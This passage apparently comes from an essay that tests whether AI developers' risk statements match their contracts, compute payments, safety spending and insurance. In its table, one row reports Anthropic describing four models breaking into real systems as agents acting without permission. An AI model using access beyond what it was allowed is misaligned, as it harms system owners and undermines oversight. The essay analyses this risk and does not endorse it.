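Suppose a developer agrees to pay $100 million for computing next year and expects to earn $120 million from it that year. If a catastrophe came first, the developer would neither earn the money nor pay the bill. A 25% chance of catastrophe therefore lowers its average profit from $20 million to $15 million, but the deal is still worth signing, as it would be at any probability below 100%.

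The timing of the payment changes this. If the developer had to pay the $100 million today for computing that would earn $120 million in several years, a 10% chance of catastrophe before then would reduce its average earnings to $108 million, and a 25% chance to $90 million. It should accept in the first case and refuse in the second. Large payments far in advance are therefore some evidence against an extreme private estimate, at least for the years before the money comes back. An executive could still expect a catastrophe later, or expect profits large enough in the good outcomes to justify the investment.

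Safety spending is a more direct comparison, because a worried company can choose to spend more. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and it didn't disclose the total. It had earlier said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. That looks low given its chief executive's risk estimates, but some safety research relies more on people than on computing, and one week may not be typical. Competition could also keep the share low even if the company were very worried.

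### Words and contracts by kind of risk

For copyright and everyday errors, developers' public statements and contracts cover roughly the same losses, so outsiders can check one against the other. The clearest conflict between the two concerns Anthropic's pirated books, although a company may settle a case even when it sincerely believes its own defense.

| Kind of risk | What developers say | What they sign or pay | Comparison |
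|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work | Anthropic believes it is fair use, but the courts haven't settled the question | Anthropic buys few licences and still fights these claims | Agree |
| Pirated books | Anthropic defended its copying in court | It paid $1.5 billion to settle | Conflict |
| Copyright claims against customers | Anthropic lists its uncapped indemnities as a risk to investors | It keeps offering them, with carve-outs | Agree |
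| Wrong answers | Developers warn that models make mistakes | They don't guarantee accuracy, and they cap what customers can recover | Agree |
| Agents acting without permission | Anthropic reports four models breaking into real systems | Customers take on most of the responsibility | Agree that there is a risk, but not comparable on its size |
| Disasters a developer could pay for | Anthropic warns that insurers may lack the capacity | OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks | Not comparable, because insurers limit what they sell |
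| Human extinction | Amodei's 10% to 25% is for a somewhat broader catastrophe, and Altman has given no figure | No existing contract could pay for it | Not comparable |
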